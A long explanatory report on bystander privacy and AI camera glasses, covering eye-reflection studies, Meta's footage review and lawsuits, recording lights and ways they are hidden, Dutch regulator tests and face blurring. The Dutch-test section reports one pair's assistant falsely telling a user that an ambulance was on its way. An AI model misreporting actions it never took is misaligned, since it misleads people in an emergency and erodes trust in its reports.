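The studies of video calls tried to identify what was on a screen. In *Seeing the World through Your Eyes*, Alzayer, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct the scene in front of a person in 3D, using only the reflections in their eyes.

A single photo shows the scene from one viewpoint. When the person moves their head, the eyes reflect the scene from slightly different positions, which gives software clues about depth. The researchers took 5 to 15 photos of each person with a fixed camera. The software used these photos to build a model that could show the scene from viewpoints no photo had captured.

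Two problems made this difficult. The reflection overlaps with the pattern of the iris, so the software had to estimate which details belonged to the eye and which to the room. It also had to work out each eye's exact position and direction, although the eyes took up a small part of the picture. In simulations, the results became much worse once the initial estimate of the eye's centre was off by more than about 1 percent of the iris's radius.

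The clearest results came from simple scenes, such as a few objects or a small plant, under bright lamps. The method also recovered rough versions of an office and an outdoor scene in natural light. The reconstructions showed shapes and colours, but the researchers did not try to read text or identify people.

Alzayer and colleagues call their conditions a "laboratory setup" because the camera had a close view of the face and the person moved on purpose. They expect video calls to be harder, since webcams record less detail, video services compress the picture, and natural movement blurs it. Their study shows that a few good photos of a person's eyes can contain the rough layout of a room, but not that someone could recover it from ordinary footage.

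### What an AI model saw in people's eyes

*Seeing the World through Your Eyes* required software designed specifically for eyes. In *EyeQ*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose vision-language models could interpret corneal reflections without special training. They wanted phones to respond to their surroundings, for example by pausing a voice assistant when another person comes near.

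Ten people used a phone in an office, in a kitchen and outdoors on a campus. In most trials the phone was about 20 or 40 centimetres from their eyes. The phone's 12-megapixel front camera did not capture enough detail in early trials, so the researchers turned the phone around and used its 48-megapixel rear camera. They collected 10,635 pictures of eyes and gave them to three of Google's Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the most objects.

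The model distinguished indoors from outdoors correctly in 96.4 percent of trials, but only 10 of the 140 trials took place outdoors. A program that always answered "indoors" would have been right 92.9 percent of the time.

The result for monitors has a similar weakness. The model reported a monitor in 87.5 percent of the office trials, where there was one, but also in 86 percent of the kitchen trials, where there was none. In the kitchen, it had usually mistaken a bright window or the inside of an open fridge for a screen. Its answer was therefore good evidence only that something bright was in front of the person.

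Lee and colleagues checked all 433 wrong answers from this model. In about two thirds, the model had misnamed a real object reflected in the eye. In the rest, the researchers found nothing in the picture that could explain the answer. The model reported a person 27 times in the office trials, although nobody else was there. In the kitchen, where a researcher sometimes walked into view, it reported a person in only 18 percent of trials. A system like this would be unreliable for recording who was in a room, because it would miss some people and report others who weren't there.

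The model did much better when the researchers told it where the person was, for example in a kitchen. Correct answers rose from 286 to 426, wrong ones fell from 433 to 210, and false detections of monitors in the kitchen almost disappeared. The model still did not detect small objects such as forks and eyeglasses.

In about one office trial in nine, the model even identified a picture of a cat on one of the screens. Better models could probably find more in the same images, because the researchers often recognised objects that the model had missed. But small objects often covered only a few pixels, which limits what any model could find.

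Lee and colleagues decided not to publish their images or train a model on them. Their ethics board had also ruled out both, partly because future AI might extract more from the pictures than current models can. Several people had declined to take part after learning that the study needed close-up pictures of their eyes. Of the ten who did take part, four did not want their images in the paper, and one said that seeing the pictures was "a bit scary".

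Withholding the images makes the results harder for others to check. But if the images were published, people could use them to train better surveillance tools, and the participants could not take their pictures back. The researchers suggest training on computer-generated eyes instead, although this would not prevent misuse of the resulting model. They also propose that phones automatically remove reflections from eyes, much as cameras already correct red-eye.

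### Do these findings apply to AI glasses?

No one appears to have published a test of whether the camera on AI glasses can capture readable reflections from a stranger's eyes, eyeglasses or face. Research on smart glasses and bystanders has mostly covered other topics. Gao and colleagues' survey includes studies of signal lights for bystanders and of microphones that record only when the wearer speaks. Lee and colleagues mention smart glasses as a possible future use, but with an inward-facing camera that photographs the wearer's own eye.

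The table shows how the existing tests were set up.

| Study | Camera | Distance | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, laboratory | 720p webcam | 40 cm | Read 10 mm capital letters in eyeglasses | Over 75% correct |
| Long and colleagues, participants' own rooms | Mostly 720p webcams | About 40 cm on average | Read headlines with 10 mm capitals in eyeglasses | Some words for 3 of 20 people |
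| Long and colleagues, websites | Participants' own webcams | Not reported | Pick one of 100 home pages from eyeglasses | Up to 94% correct, but nothing for 2 of 10 people |
| Alzayer and colleagues | Sony camera, close view of the face | Not reported | Rebuild a scene from the eyes | Rough shapes and colours |
| Huang and colleagues | Laptop webcams | Up to 1 m in a separate test | Pick one of 28 programs from light on the face | 99.32% correct |
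| Lee and colleagues | 48-megapixel phone camera | Mostly 20 or 40 cm | Name the setting and objects from the eyes | 96.4% correct for indoors or outdoors |

One difference between these tests and a wearer looking at a stranger is the position of the camera. A webcam is attached to the screen whose reflection it captures, but the visitor to the accounting office could be standing anywhere in the room while the receptionist looks at his monitor. If she is off to one side, his glasses may reflect a wall towards her camera instead of the text on his screen.

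The visitor would also normally be further from the receptionist's eyes than the cameras were in the tests, since people rarely stand 40 centimetres from a stranger's face. FaceTell worked at up to a metre, but in that test the person moved away from the screen and the webcam together. The receptionist would stay close to his monitor and only the visitor's camera would be further away, so the results do not show how well the method would work for her.

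The people in the tests also cooperated. Lee and colleagues asked participants to move a little more slowly than usual and to pause when they looked at something, and used software that focused the camera on the eye. A camera on glasses instead captures a whole scene while both the wearer and the other person move. FaceTell was also trained on labelled recordings of people using each program. A visitor would not normally have such recordings for a receptionist she has just met.

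Other differences could make reflections easier for the wearer to read. During a live AI session, someone across a café table could be on camera long enough for the glasses to capture a few unusually clear frames. The glasses also capture the rest of the room, which could give a model the kind of context that reduced errors in *EyeQ*. Someone who saves the footage could analyse it again when better models appear.

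The combined effect of these differences can't be calculated from the published results. A useful test would film volunteers through real AI glasses at the distances people keep in shops, offices and cafés. It would need to count wrong answers as well as right ones, since a model that wrongly reports a monitor in almost every kitchen can still score well in an office. It should also include mirrors and windows, which none of the four studies included.

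For now, there is better evidence that AI glasses can capture private information directly, as in Orenbach and Wool's password tests, than from reflections. A visitor may be able to see a receptionist's screen just by walking around the desk.

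## Who sees the footage after it leaves the glasses?

If the visitor's glasses recorded the receptionist's screen, who can see the picture depends mainly on whether the visitor took it for herself or for the AI. Meta does not train its AI on pictures that stay in the wearer's own gallery, even if the wearer took them with a voice command, according to Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a guide for staff who sell the glasses.

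But the visitor was running a live AI session, so her pictures went to Meta. Contractors sometimes review what wearers share with Meta AI, and Meta can use it to train its models. TechRadar's *Watch out* quotes Meta's Emil Vazquez confirming that images and videos shared with the assistant "may be used to improve it". According to Sunglass Hut, Meta has also used people's interactions with the assistant in the European Union for this purpose since 27 May 2026.

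The same guide encourages sales staff to acknowledge a customer's worries honestly and then shift the focus to "photo privacy" and the recording light. The promises staff can truthfully make about photos apply to the gallery, but a customer could easily assume that they also cover the pictures the assistant takes.

| What the glasses record | Where it goes | Who may review it | Can Meta train AI on it? | What the wearer can do |
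|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos for the gallery | The glasses and phone | Nobody at Meta, unless the wearer shares them | No, unless the wearer shares them | Delete or share them |
| Pictures for AI questions | Meta's servers | Contractors, sometimes | Yes | Turn off storage, or turn off "Hey Meta" |
| Voice requests, with background sound | Meta's servers, usually for up to a year | Trained reviewers | Yes | Delete them later, but usually not turn off storage |
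| Clips the wearer posts | The platform the wearer chooses | Anyone who can see the post | Depends on the platform | Delete the post, but not other people's copies |

### What the wearer can switch off

MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta emailed wearers about two changes in April 2025. The assistant's use of the camera would stay on unless the wearer turned off "Hey Meta", and wearers could no longer stop Meta from storing their voice recordings. Turning off "Hey Meta" is a serious loss for a blind wearer who uses the assistant to find out what is in a room. Wearers can turn off the storage of pictures from AI features, but each picture still has to reach Meta's servers before the assistant can answer.

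The voice recordings matter to bystanders because they include background sound. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta keeps recordings and transcripts for up to a year to improve its products. If Meta's systems detect that the glasses started recording by mistake, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of detection. Wearers can delete recordings sooner in the app, and Engadget notes that they may be surprised by how many they find there.

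Meta changes the pitch of recordings before its reviewers hear them, which partly disguises voices but leaves the words intact. If a receptionist reads a client's name and address over the phone while a visitor is talking to her glasses, a reviewer could still hear the name and address.

Meta used to offer more choice. Wearers of the older Ray-Ban Stories could turn off voice storage and still use voice controls, and Meta then deleted each recording immediately after processing it. So at least simple voice commands can work without Meta keeping the recordings.

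Other makers' glasses have different terms. Samsung's first pair runs Google's Gemini model, so how a bystander's picture is handled will depend partly on Google. Bystanders who can't tell camera glasses from ordinary ones are even less likely to know which company's terms apply.

### What data workers in Kenya described

Human reviewers help train AI models through data annotation, which means labelling pictures, video or sound. A worker might mark which part of a picture shows a lamp. Some of this work for Meta's glasses went to Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi.

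The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation of this work on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. They worked with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist based in Kenya. They interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at various levels, including several who annotated images, video or speech for Meta's AI systems. Some had worked on projects other than the glasses, so fewer could describe the glasses footage first-hand.

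Workers said they had seen bank cards and watched people walk out of bathrooms naked, change clothes and have sex. "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies," one said, in The Decoder's translation. Fortune (2026) quoted another worker on the people making the videos: "I don’t think they know, because if they knew they wouldn’t be recording".

News reports mostly described this as a breach of the wearers' privacy, but the camera points away from the wearer. Unless the wearer was looking in a mirror or had taken the glasses off, the person undressing in such a clip was somebody else, perhaps a partner or a housemate. That person is a bystander, even if they are at home and know the wearer well.

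Meta says it filters the material to remove identifying information before people review it. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports on a lawsuit against the company alleging that some workers saw identifiable faces anyway. That could happen if the software failed to detect a face. Even blurring every face would not hide a naked body or the number on a bank card, so the workers would still have seen much of what upset them.

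### How such private footage could reach a reviewer

Probably few wearers wanted an AI model to look at someone in the bathroom. UploadVR, a news site that covers headsets and smart glasses, suggests accidental activation as one explanation. After an update, an ordinary question such as "what kind of plant is this?" was enough to make the glasses take a picture. If the glasses mistook another sound for "Hey Meta", they could photograph whatever was in front of the wearer and send it to Meta without the wearer intending it.

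This is plausible for single photos, but the workers also described videos, which a mistaken photo can't explain. Live AI sessions can produce video clips, as UploadVR points out, and a wearer might forget that a session is running. None of this establishes how any particular clip reached Nairobi.

Reports also differ on how much choice the wearers had. Fortune traced the footage to people who had opted into sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder reported that users could not turn the processing off. Both could be partly right, because a wearer may be able to refuse storage but not the upload that the assistant needs. In either case, the person filmed in the bathroom had no choice.

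### Meta's answer

Meta did not deny that people review footage. It says that contractors sometimes look at what users share with Meta AI, that it filters this material first, and that many other companies do the same. The last point may well be true, but it is a weak defence for recording bystanders, because they have not chosen to use the product as someone typing a question into a chatbot has.

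Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, a claim Sama rejected. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) highlights the timing. The timing alone does not show whether Meta was punishing the workers for talking or dropping a supplier it considered careless, but other annotators may now hesitate to speak to journalists.

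Regulators in the United Kingdom and Kenya opened investigations. Human review remained part of Meta's policy. In September 2026 a spokesperson told Hong that if people use Meta AI, "we may review that data" to improve products.

### Buyers go to court

The first lawsuit came within a week of the investigation. On 4 March 2026 Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of Los Angeles sued Meta and Luxottica of America in a federal court in northern California. According to MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?*, they had bought the glasses relying on assurances about privacy. Their case, Bartone v. Meta, is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a much larger group.

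The claim is mainly about advertising. Meta had marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", and the plaintiffs say it concealed that strangers overseas could watch the recordings. In the *Bartone v Meta and Luxottica first amended complaint* (2026), their lawyers argue that customers pay more for products they believe to be private. On this theory, a buyer lost money even if no contractor ever opened her videos, because she paid extra for privacy she did not get.

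Several similar suits followed in March, as listed in Truth in Advertising's *Meta AI “Smart” Glasses*. They differ in whom they blame and which laws they use:

- Peter Canady, in the *Canady v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026), alleges that the glasses make and keep recordings even when the owner does not intend to record anything.
- Steven Beltran and two others also sued Sama, in the *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc. Complaint* (2026).
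- Tim Burman relies on California laws against eavesdropping and unauthorised access to computer data, as well as consumer law. In the *Tim Burman vs Meta Platforms Complaint* (2026), he argues that Meta also violated the privacy of buyers' children.

In a later suit, a user alleges that his glasses recorded audio of several conversations although he had not said the words that start the assistant, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. If he is right, the people he was talking to were recorded too.

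### Bystanders join the case

A bystander can't use the buyers' main argument, because she saw no advertisement and paid nothing. She has to show that recording her, or what Meta did with the recording, was unlawful in itself.

On 31 August 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers in Bartone v. Meta filed an amended complaint that added people who had never bought or worn the glasses. They argue that even a bystander who notices the camera and agrees to appear in a video has not agreed to what happens to the footage afterwards, because Meta has "made no effort to disclose these practices to bystanders". This seems to be the strongest part of their case, because a man who smiles for a friend's holiday photo has no reason to expect that a contractor in another country will look at it. The photo would have stayed on the friend's phone if the friend had used only the gallery.

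*Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (The News International, 2026) describes what appears to be the same filing, which runs to 230 pages and has more than 70 plaintiffs, including buyers and people the glasses recorded. They accuse Meta of fraud and false advertising and want the court to stop it from adding biometric tools such as face recognition. *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the suit combines wiretapping claims with the theory that the glasses are a defective product. The defect theory might suit bystanders better than the false advertising claim, since a defective product can hurt people who never bought it.

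Meta disputes the allegations and says it will fight them. In the autumn of 2026, the case was still open, the claims had not been proved in court, and the bystander class was only proposed. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg, writing in Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, see the case as a test of whether privacy law adequately covers people who don't use the product.

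The hardest part for a bystander could be proving that their image was used. Meta has asked a judge in Illinois to dismiss a separate case about training AI on faces from Facebook and Instagram, arguing partly that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their specific photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Those plaintiffs at least have accounts with Meta, while someone who walked past a pair of glasses has no account to point to and usually no copy of the picture.

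### Why it is hard for a bystander to have a recording deleted

Some privacy laws give people the right to see the data a company holds about them and to have it deleted. The woman who walked past the parking sign probably has no idea that the traveller's glasses photographed her, so she has no reason to make such a request.

If she suspected it, the simplest solution would be for the traveller to delete the photo from his app, but she would have to find him, and he may not know that she is in it. Two US senators have asked Meta whether bystanders can have such data deleted. Even a company that wanted to help would struggle to find her picture, because it is stored among a stranger's requests, in an exchange about parking that doesn't mention her name.

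Meta could search for her face if she sent it a photo of herself. To protect her privacy this way, it would have to compute faceprints for everyone in its stored pictures and compare them with hers. Asking her for the time and place would be less intrusive, if Meta keeps those details with its pictures, but employees might still have to look through photos of other people to find the right one.

Meta would also have to check that she is the person in the photo. Otherwise a stalker could pose as his victim and request every picture of her, which might reveal where she had been. If a company cannot look people up by face, it is harder for it to answer honest requests, but also harder for others to abuse the process.

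A bystander is most likely to learn of a recording when the wearer posts it, and by then it may be too late to delete it. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg describe a TikTok video of a woman that included her phone number and got 1.3 million views. Strangers flooded her with calls and messages. Meta can remove videos that break its rules from Facebook and Instagram, but it can't remove them from TikTok or delete copies that viewers have saved.

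Meta promises to stop using a voice recording for product improvement once the wearer deletes it, but deleting the recording does not undo any training already done with it.

Deleting pictures automatically as soon as the assistant answers would avoid much of this. The woman would not need to know about the photo, find the traveller or send Meta a picture of her face. Wearers would lose the images in their chat history, and Meta would lose training material. Meta accepted a similar loss with Ray-Ban Stories, when it deleted the voice recordings of wearers who had turned storage off.

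## Does a recording light warn the people nearby?

Makers of camera glasses rely mostly on one small light to tell other people that the camera is on. Meta cited this light when two students used its glasses to identify strangers, and Meta's retailers mention it to worried customers. The light protects bystanders only if it is on whenever the camera is and the wearer cannot hide it. Bystanders must also see the light, know what it means and be able to do something in response.

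### How Meta's light changed

The light on Ray-Ban Stories, the glasses that Irish and Italian regulators questioned in 2021, was 0.9 millimetres wide. Meta replaced it with a blinking 2-millimetre light, which has about five times the area, on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses of 2023. How far away people can see a light also depends on its brightness and the brightness of the surroundings. Meta's paper on bystander privacy doesn't give a brightness or a viewing distance.

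Meta also added tamper detection, which is meant to stop the camera if the wearer covers the light while taking a photo or video. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Meta announced an update to its second-generation glasses in July 2026 that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect that the light has been damaged or destroyed. The larger light helps people near wearers who leave it visible, while the two shut-offs are aimed at wearers who want to record unnoticed.

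### Why the light stays dark for AI questions

None of this matters when the light is off by design, as it is for AI features on every model since the 2023 one. Meta explained this policy in its paper, which is dated July 2025 but has 2026 in its web address. Meta argues that people can become "conditioned" to any signal, so if the light blinked during every exchange with the assistant, they might stop noticing it and miss it when someone was filming them.

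The claim that people were starting to ignore the light is plausible for live AI, where the light could blink at the same people for an hour. It is less convincing for a question about a parking sign, which needs one photo and perhaps one short blink. The 2023 glasses still light up for every use of the camera, which Meta attributes to their "device architecture", so the company could have tested the claim by comparing how well people notice filming around the older and newer models. Meta reports no such comparison in its paper and offers no other evidence for the claim.

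The policy has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Meta writes that bystanders can trust a lit LED to mean that the wearer is taking photos or videos. But bystanders probably want to know when the camera is not capturing them, and an unlit LED no longer shows that. It means only that the wearer isn't taking a picture for the gallery, unless the glasses are the 2023 model, which bystanders would have to recognise by sight.

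Meta assumes that bystanders care most about pictures the wearer may share. Many probably do, but some would mind a picture on Meta's servers more than one in a friend's holiday album.

A separate signal for AI features, such as a dim steady light, would let an attentive person tell a working camera from an idle one, though people would have to learn two signals when many don't know the first. The choice of whether to show a light will come up again if Meta sells its "super-sensing" prototype, since executives have discussed keeping the light off while it runs.

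Instead of the light, Meta promises to protect people through steps such as removing key identifying information. If the software works well, it could protect a bystander better than a light, which removes nothing from the picture. But the bystander cannot see whether the software is working. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that people who don't know automatic protection exists have no reason to trust the device, however good the protection is.

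### How many people notice a small light?

The clearest numbers on whether people notice a recording light come from laptops. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested this with the light that comes on when a webcam is recording. Some participants worked on the computer, while others sat in front of it and did a task on paper. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added on-screen symbols to make the warning more obvious.

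| Task | Noticed the existing light | Noticed the new indicator |
|---|---|---|
| On the computer | 45% | 93% |
| On paper, in front of the computer | 5% | 59% |

The participants were sitting right in front of the light, yet more than half of those using the computer missed it, as did almost everyone whose attention was on paper. Far more people noticed the new indicator, so the low figures were partly due to the original light's design. The study did not test what happens when people see a signal too often, but it suggests that a more noticeable signal can help a great deal. Meta's paper, however, considers only how often to show the existing one.

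The percentages do not apply to glasses. People look at each other's faces during a conversation, so they may notice a blinking light beside someone's eye more readily than one above a screen. A passer-by several metres away, in sunlight and looking at her phone, may be less likely to notice it. The symbols that worked so well appeared on the participants' own screens, but a stranger's glasses have no access to a bystander's screen.

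There is less research on glasses themselves. Gao and colleagues describe a study in which 15 wearers reported that glare, distance and crowds could make the light hard for others to notice, and that people unfamiliar with the glasses might not understand it, so the wearers had to explain it. The study recorded the wearers' impressions and did not measure how many bystanders noticed the light. Wang and colleagues add that a light does not warn people who are distracted, facing the other way or unable to see well.

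*Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) uses the term "situational impairment" for part of this problem. While steering a pushchair through a crowd, a man with perfect eyesight is no better at spotting a 2-millimetre light than someone who sees poorly. The paper argues that a useful indicator must be noticeable and intuitive, and cites earlier work that found ordinary status lights too subtle.

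Meta's recording light is not very intuitive. A small white blink on a pair of glasses could just as well mean a phone call or a low battery, and someone who mistakes them for ordinary glasses has no reason to think of a camera. The Dutch broadcaster AVROTROS also says in EenVandaag's *Wat als je 'stiekem' gefilmd blijkt door een camerabril?* (2026) that, despite the light, people nearby find it hard to tell whether a wearer is only looking or also filming.

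### The Dutch tests of six pairs

In September and October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested six pairs of AI camera glasses sold in the Netherlands. They cost from under €100 to over €500, according to KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) reports that the AP did not name the brands because the six were only a sample.

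Only one of the six pairs had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions. Most of the others used white light, and some lights were too dim or did not blink. anoni.net's *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026), which summarises the AP's full report, also reports that all but one pair kept recording when their lights were covered. The manufacturers had said this should not be possible. The AP considers it technically feasible to stop a camera when something blocks its light, and the remaining pair did stop.

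Five of the six products failed, which is a poor result, but the failure rate among glasses in use may be different because the test gave a model that few people buy the same weight as a bestseller. Meta makes most of the pairs in use, and the AP has not disclosed whether any of the six were Meta's.

The AP found other problems that a better light would not solve:

- All the AI features it tested sent data to outside servers, mostly beyond the European Union, and wearers could not learn which AI models handled their data or which companies received it. One pair sent data to a server in China, although its privacy statement named Singapore.
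- Several pairs had a serious security flaw that let someone nearby connect without the owner's login details. That person could take photos and videos, or retrieve recordings that the owner had not yet moved to a phone.
- One pair made a recording during the tests without the user noticing.

The security flaw means that the wearer may need the warning too. Normally the wearer knows when the camera is on, and the light is for everyone else. If a stranger has taken control of the glasses, the wearer may not know the camera is on and cannot see a light on the front of the frame. The camera could then film the wearer's family at home without anyone in the room having chosen to record.

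The AP also tried two of the pairs in staged situations. When a user asked one pair for help with resuscitation, it said several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one, according to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026). On 19 November the AP advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. It accepted that the glasses can be valuable to people who see poorly or have trouble reading, but said these users need reliable technology too. It asked makers to ensure that wearers cannot easily hide the light while recording, and advised venue owners to ban the glasses in their house rules.

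The digital rights group Bits of Freedom thought this far too mild. Its director, Evelyn Austin, wrote in *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026) that people can get product reviews from consumer organisations and that the regulator's job is to enforce privacy law. She wants the glasses, which the group calls "gluurbrillen" (peeping glasses), taken off the market. Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, argued that simply banning everything gains some time but cannot last, and that society has to learn to live with risky AI products.

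Austin has a point that a warning to buyers protects people who were thinking of buying, and helps bystanders only if enough of those people listen. The advice to venues is more useful to bystanders, at least indoors. It doesn't help them on the street, where they again depend on the recording light.

### Hidden lights and altered glasses

The Dutch Consumers' Association covered the light on a pair of Ray-Ban Metas and could still record video, even after Meta's latest privacy updates of 2 September 2026, according to ioplus' *Consumer Association warns* (2026). Engadget's Karissa Bell tried an accessory sold to hide the light on her second-generation pair outdoors. The light was undetectable and the glasses never gave a tamper warning, as The Next Web's *A $2 sticker defeats the one feature holding Meta's 'pervert glasses' together* reports. On this evidence, Meta's detection does not catch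 every attempt to block the light, though it may well catch some.

The Consumers' Association also examined the uncovered light and found that it was not always clearly visible in bright sunlight or when the wearer was some distance away. The camera could still capture usable, high-quality images from a distance. So even if the wearer has done nothing to hide the light, the glasses can film someone well from a distance at which that person has little chance of seeing it.

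Products that hide the light are cheap and easy to find. Sellers in the United States market them as "privacy" accessories, and a Chinese newspaper found similar ones online for 2 to 10 yuan, under two dollars. There is also a trade in altered glasses. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta's Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* describes a hobbyist who disables the light for a small fee and has a growing number of customers around the United States.

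Nobody seems to know how many altered pairs are in use. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026 Meta said it was removing Facebook Marketplace listings for such services and might ban accounts or take legal action against the people behind them. Meta can't police every other place where people advertise. The July update matters more because it is meant to stop altered glasses from working as cameras. An independent test could settle fairly quickly whether it does so on pairs that people had already altered.

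Even a few pairs of glasses altered to film with the light off make the light less useful. People who have never heard of the light are no worse off, but those who have learned to check for it may see that it is off and relax while they are being filmed. This risk grows as Meta teaches people to rely on the light.

### Finding out from the video

People often find out that someone filmed them only once the video is online. CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (2026) reports that Toluwa Omitowoju, the woman filmed in an airport lounge, found out when friends and people she had not talked to in years sent her the clip, which by her estimate had more than 200,000 views. *Why smart glasses threaten privacy of women and children* (Hummel, 2026) describes other videos of people who say they had no idea they were being filmed. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims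 of online violence, says it is not uncommon for victims to discover footage years later, Eunews reports.

In 2026 Meta banned harassment filmed with its glasses, but weeks later an investigation found hundreds of such videos still online, according to The Next Web. A count of videos can't show how many people the glasses have recorded without their knowledge, since most recordings are never posted. It also gives little indication of whether the lights were altered, because someone being chatted up by a stranger may not notice a working light blink, or may not know what it means.

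Even a bystander who notices the light and understands it gets the warning too late for a photo, because the light comes on as the camera takes the picture. With a video, the bystander has more time and can turn away, leave or ask the wearer to stop, but all of these are easier in a park than at work. A receptionist in an accounting office can hardly walk out on a client who is wearing the glasses, and he might think that objecting to them would do him more harm than being recorded.

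The light also gives her no control over the recording. It doesn't reveal who the wearer is or where the video will go, and if she asks him to delete it, he can refuse or demand money, as the man in the London shop did. EenVandaag concludes that someone who finds such images online has limited options.

### Sound, shutters and other warnings

A sound would reach blind people and people facing away, who can't see the light. Meta rejected a shutter sound in July 2026, arguing that one loud enough for people nearby to hear would not be practical for glasses. That objection has some merit. A click loud enough to hear across a busy street would be unpleasant in a library, and a single click at the start of a ten-minute video would not warn anyone who arrived later. If a blind wearer asked the assistant about every room, the glasses would click all day. But a quiet click would work well at a café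 table, where a conversation partner most needs the warning, and Meta could combine it with the light.

South Korea's privacy regulator met Samsung staff in late July 2026 to discuss a recording light or sound for the company's new glasses, anoni.net reports. Samsung says that covering or damaging its light stops the camera immediately. Two tests contradicted a similar promise from Meta, so buyers and regulators have good reason to wait for an outside test of Samsung's claim.

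A stronger signal is also more of a nuisance. Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 human-computer interaction researchers and experienced wearers in pairs, and had them rate 12 privacy technologies. One conflict they identified is that a warning that reliably informs bystanders also interrupts what people are doing. They suggest keeping the signal unobtrusive in public spaces and relying on automatic protection in sensitive ones. Wearers also have reason to prefer a discreet signal, given how shop staff reacted to Steve Mann's clicking camera.

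Meta's light signals photos and videos, so microphones need their own warning. Gao and colleagues describe a microphone system with a visible indicator, which researchers tested partly by showing videos to 150 people. On some measures of privacy and social fear, a speech-activated microphone did better than one that records continuously. People's comfort may therefore depend on what the device records as well as how it shows that it is recording.

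A phone app can also give some warning. Nearby Glasses, a free app for Android and iPhone, looks for the Bluetooth signals of known manufacturers and alerts its user when it finds one. It misses brands that aren't on its list and can mistake a virtual reality headset for glasses, according to anoni.net. More importantly, it can only show that glasses are nearby, not that they are recording. In a city where thousands of people wear them, its user would soon get so many alerts that they might tune them out, as Meta worries people would with a constant signal.

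When a visible shutter over the lens is closed, people can see that the camera is blocked. Unlike with a recording light, they don't have to trust software or know what a blink means. *Smart Webcam Cover* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites a figure of 59 percent of Americans who already cover their webcams by hand. But in the paper's survey of 200 users, 61.5 percent sometimes forgot to put the cover back.

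Their solution was a thin film that blocks the webcam by default, clears when the user uncovers it, and blocks it again after use. Twenty people who used webcam covers judged it from a video of a prototype, so the study is better evidence of whether people would trust such a cover than of how well it works. Wang and colleagues mention a wearable version of the idea, PrivacEye, which closes a mechanical shutter when the wearer's eye movements suggest a private situation.

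A shutter on glasses would need to be large enough for other people to see, which conflicts with making the glasses look ordinary. It also would not block the microphones. A person across the room might find a closed shutter as hard to see as a lit LED, but failing to see the shutter would be less harmful. She would be wary of a camera that was off, while failing to see the LED would lead her to trust a camera that was on. The shutter could stay closed for most of the day on glasses that take pictures only on command, but it would be little use on always-on glasses, which need the lens uncovered nearly all the time.

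## Can software remove bystanders from the images?

A shutter blocks the whole picture, but software could hide only the people in it, or withhold only the pictures that show something private. Bystanders would not have to notice the glasses or do anything. Meta promises this kind of protection when its assistant uses the camera while the recording light stays off.

Researchers have built and tested several systems that try to do this. The best hid more than 98 percent of faces in some tests, but a long recording has so many frames that a few will usually still show a face clearly. Even when a face is hidden, much else can identify the person.

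### Blurring every face and number plate

Meta built a system called EgoBlur for its Project Aria research glasses. In Facebook's *Privacy Matters* (2020), the company promised to automatically blur faces and number plates in anything the glasses recorded in public.

EgoBlur uses a neural network to draw a box around everything that looks like a face or a number plate and give each box a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the software applies a Gaussian blur inside the box, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours until the details are no longer visible.

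Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023) tested the EgoBlur system on 18,508 frames from Aria glasses, in which people had marked 23,242 faces by hand. The table shows the share of those faces the system found.

| Faces in the Aria footage | Colour camera | Greyscale cameras |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Not facing the camera | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| Partly covered | 89.2% | 87.6% |
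| In poor light | 85.4% | 75.8% |
| Cut off | 43.0% | 50.2% |

The last row matters most for passersby, because someone who crosses the picture is cut off by its edge when entering and leaving. Some of these misses may be less serious than they look, because a face counted as found only if the software's box matched the hand-drawn one closely enough. EgoBlur may have blurred part of a face that was counted as missed.

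The system did better on a collection of videos of people from seven countries, finding 99.8 percent of faces. The rates for different ages, genders and skin tones were within one percentage point of each other. It also found 99.2 percent of number plates in colour footage, although Meta's staff had recorded all of that footage in the company's office car parks.

Results from one kind of footage may not carry over to another. *EgoBlur*'s default setting missed many objects in driving footage, according to *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026), so the researchers also ran it with a lower confidence threshold. A lower threshold catches more faces but also blurs more things that aren't faces. Similarly, when the researchers let their own system look for extremely small faces, it found a few more but made about five times as many false detections.

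Software can miss faces because their size varies from a few pixels to the whole picture. *InFlux++* (2026), a collection of videos with a lot of zooming, ran a face detector on each picture at three resolutions and combined the results, because one scale did not reliably catch every face. This takes more computing than a single pass.

### The frames that slip through

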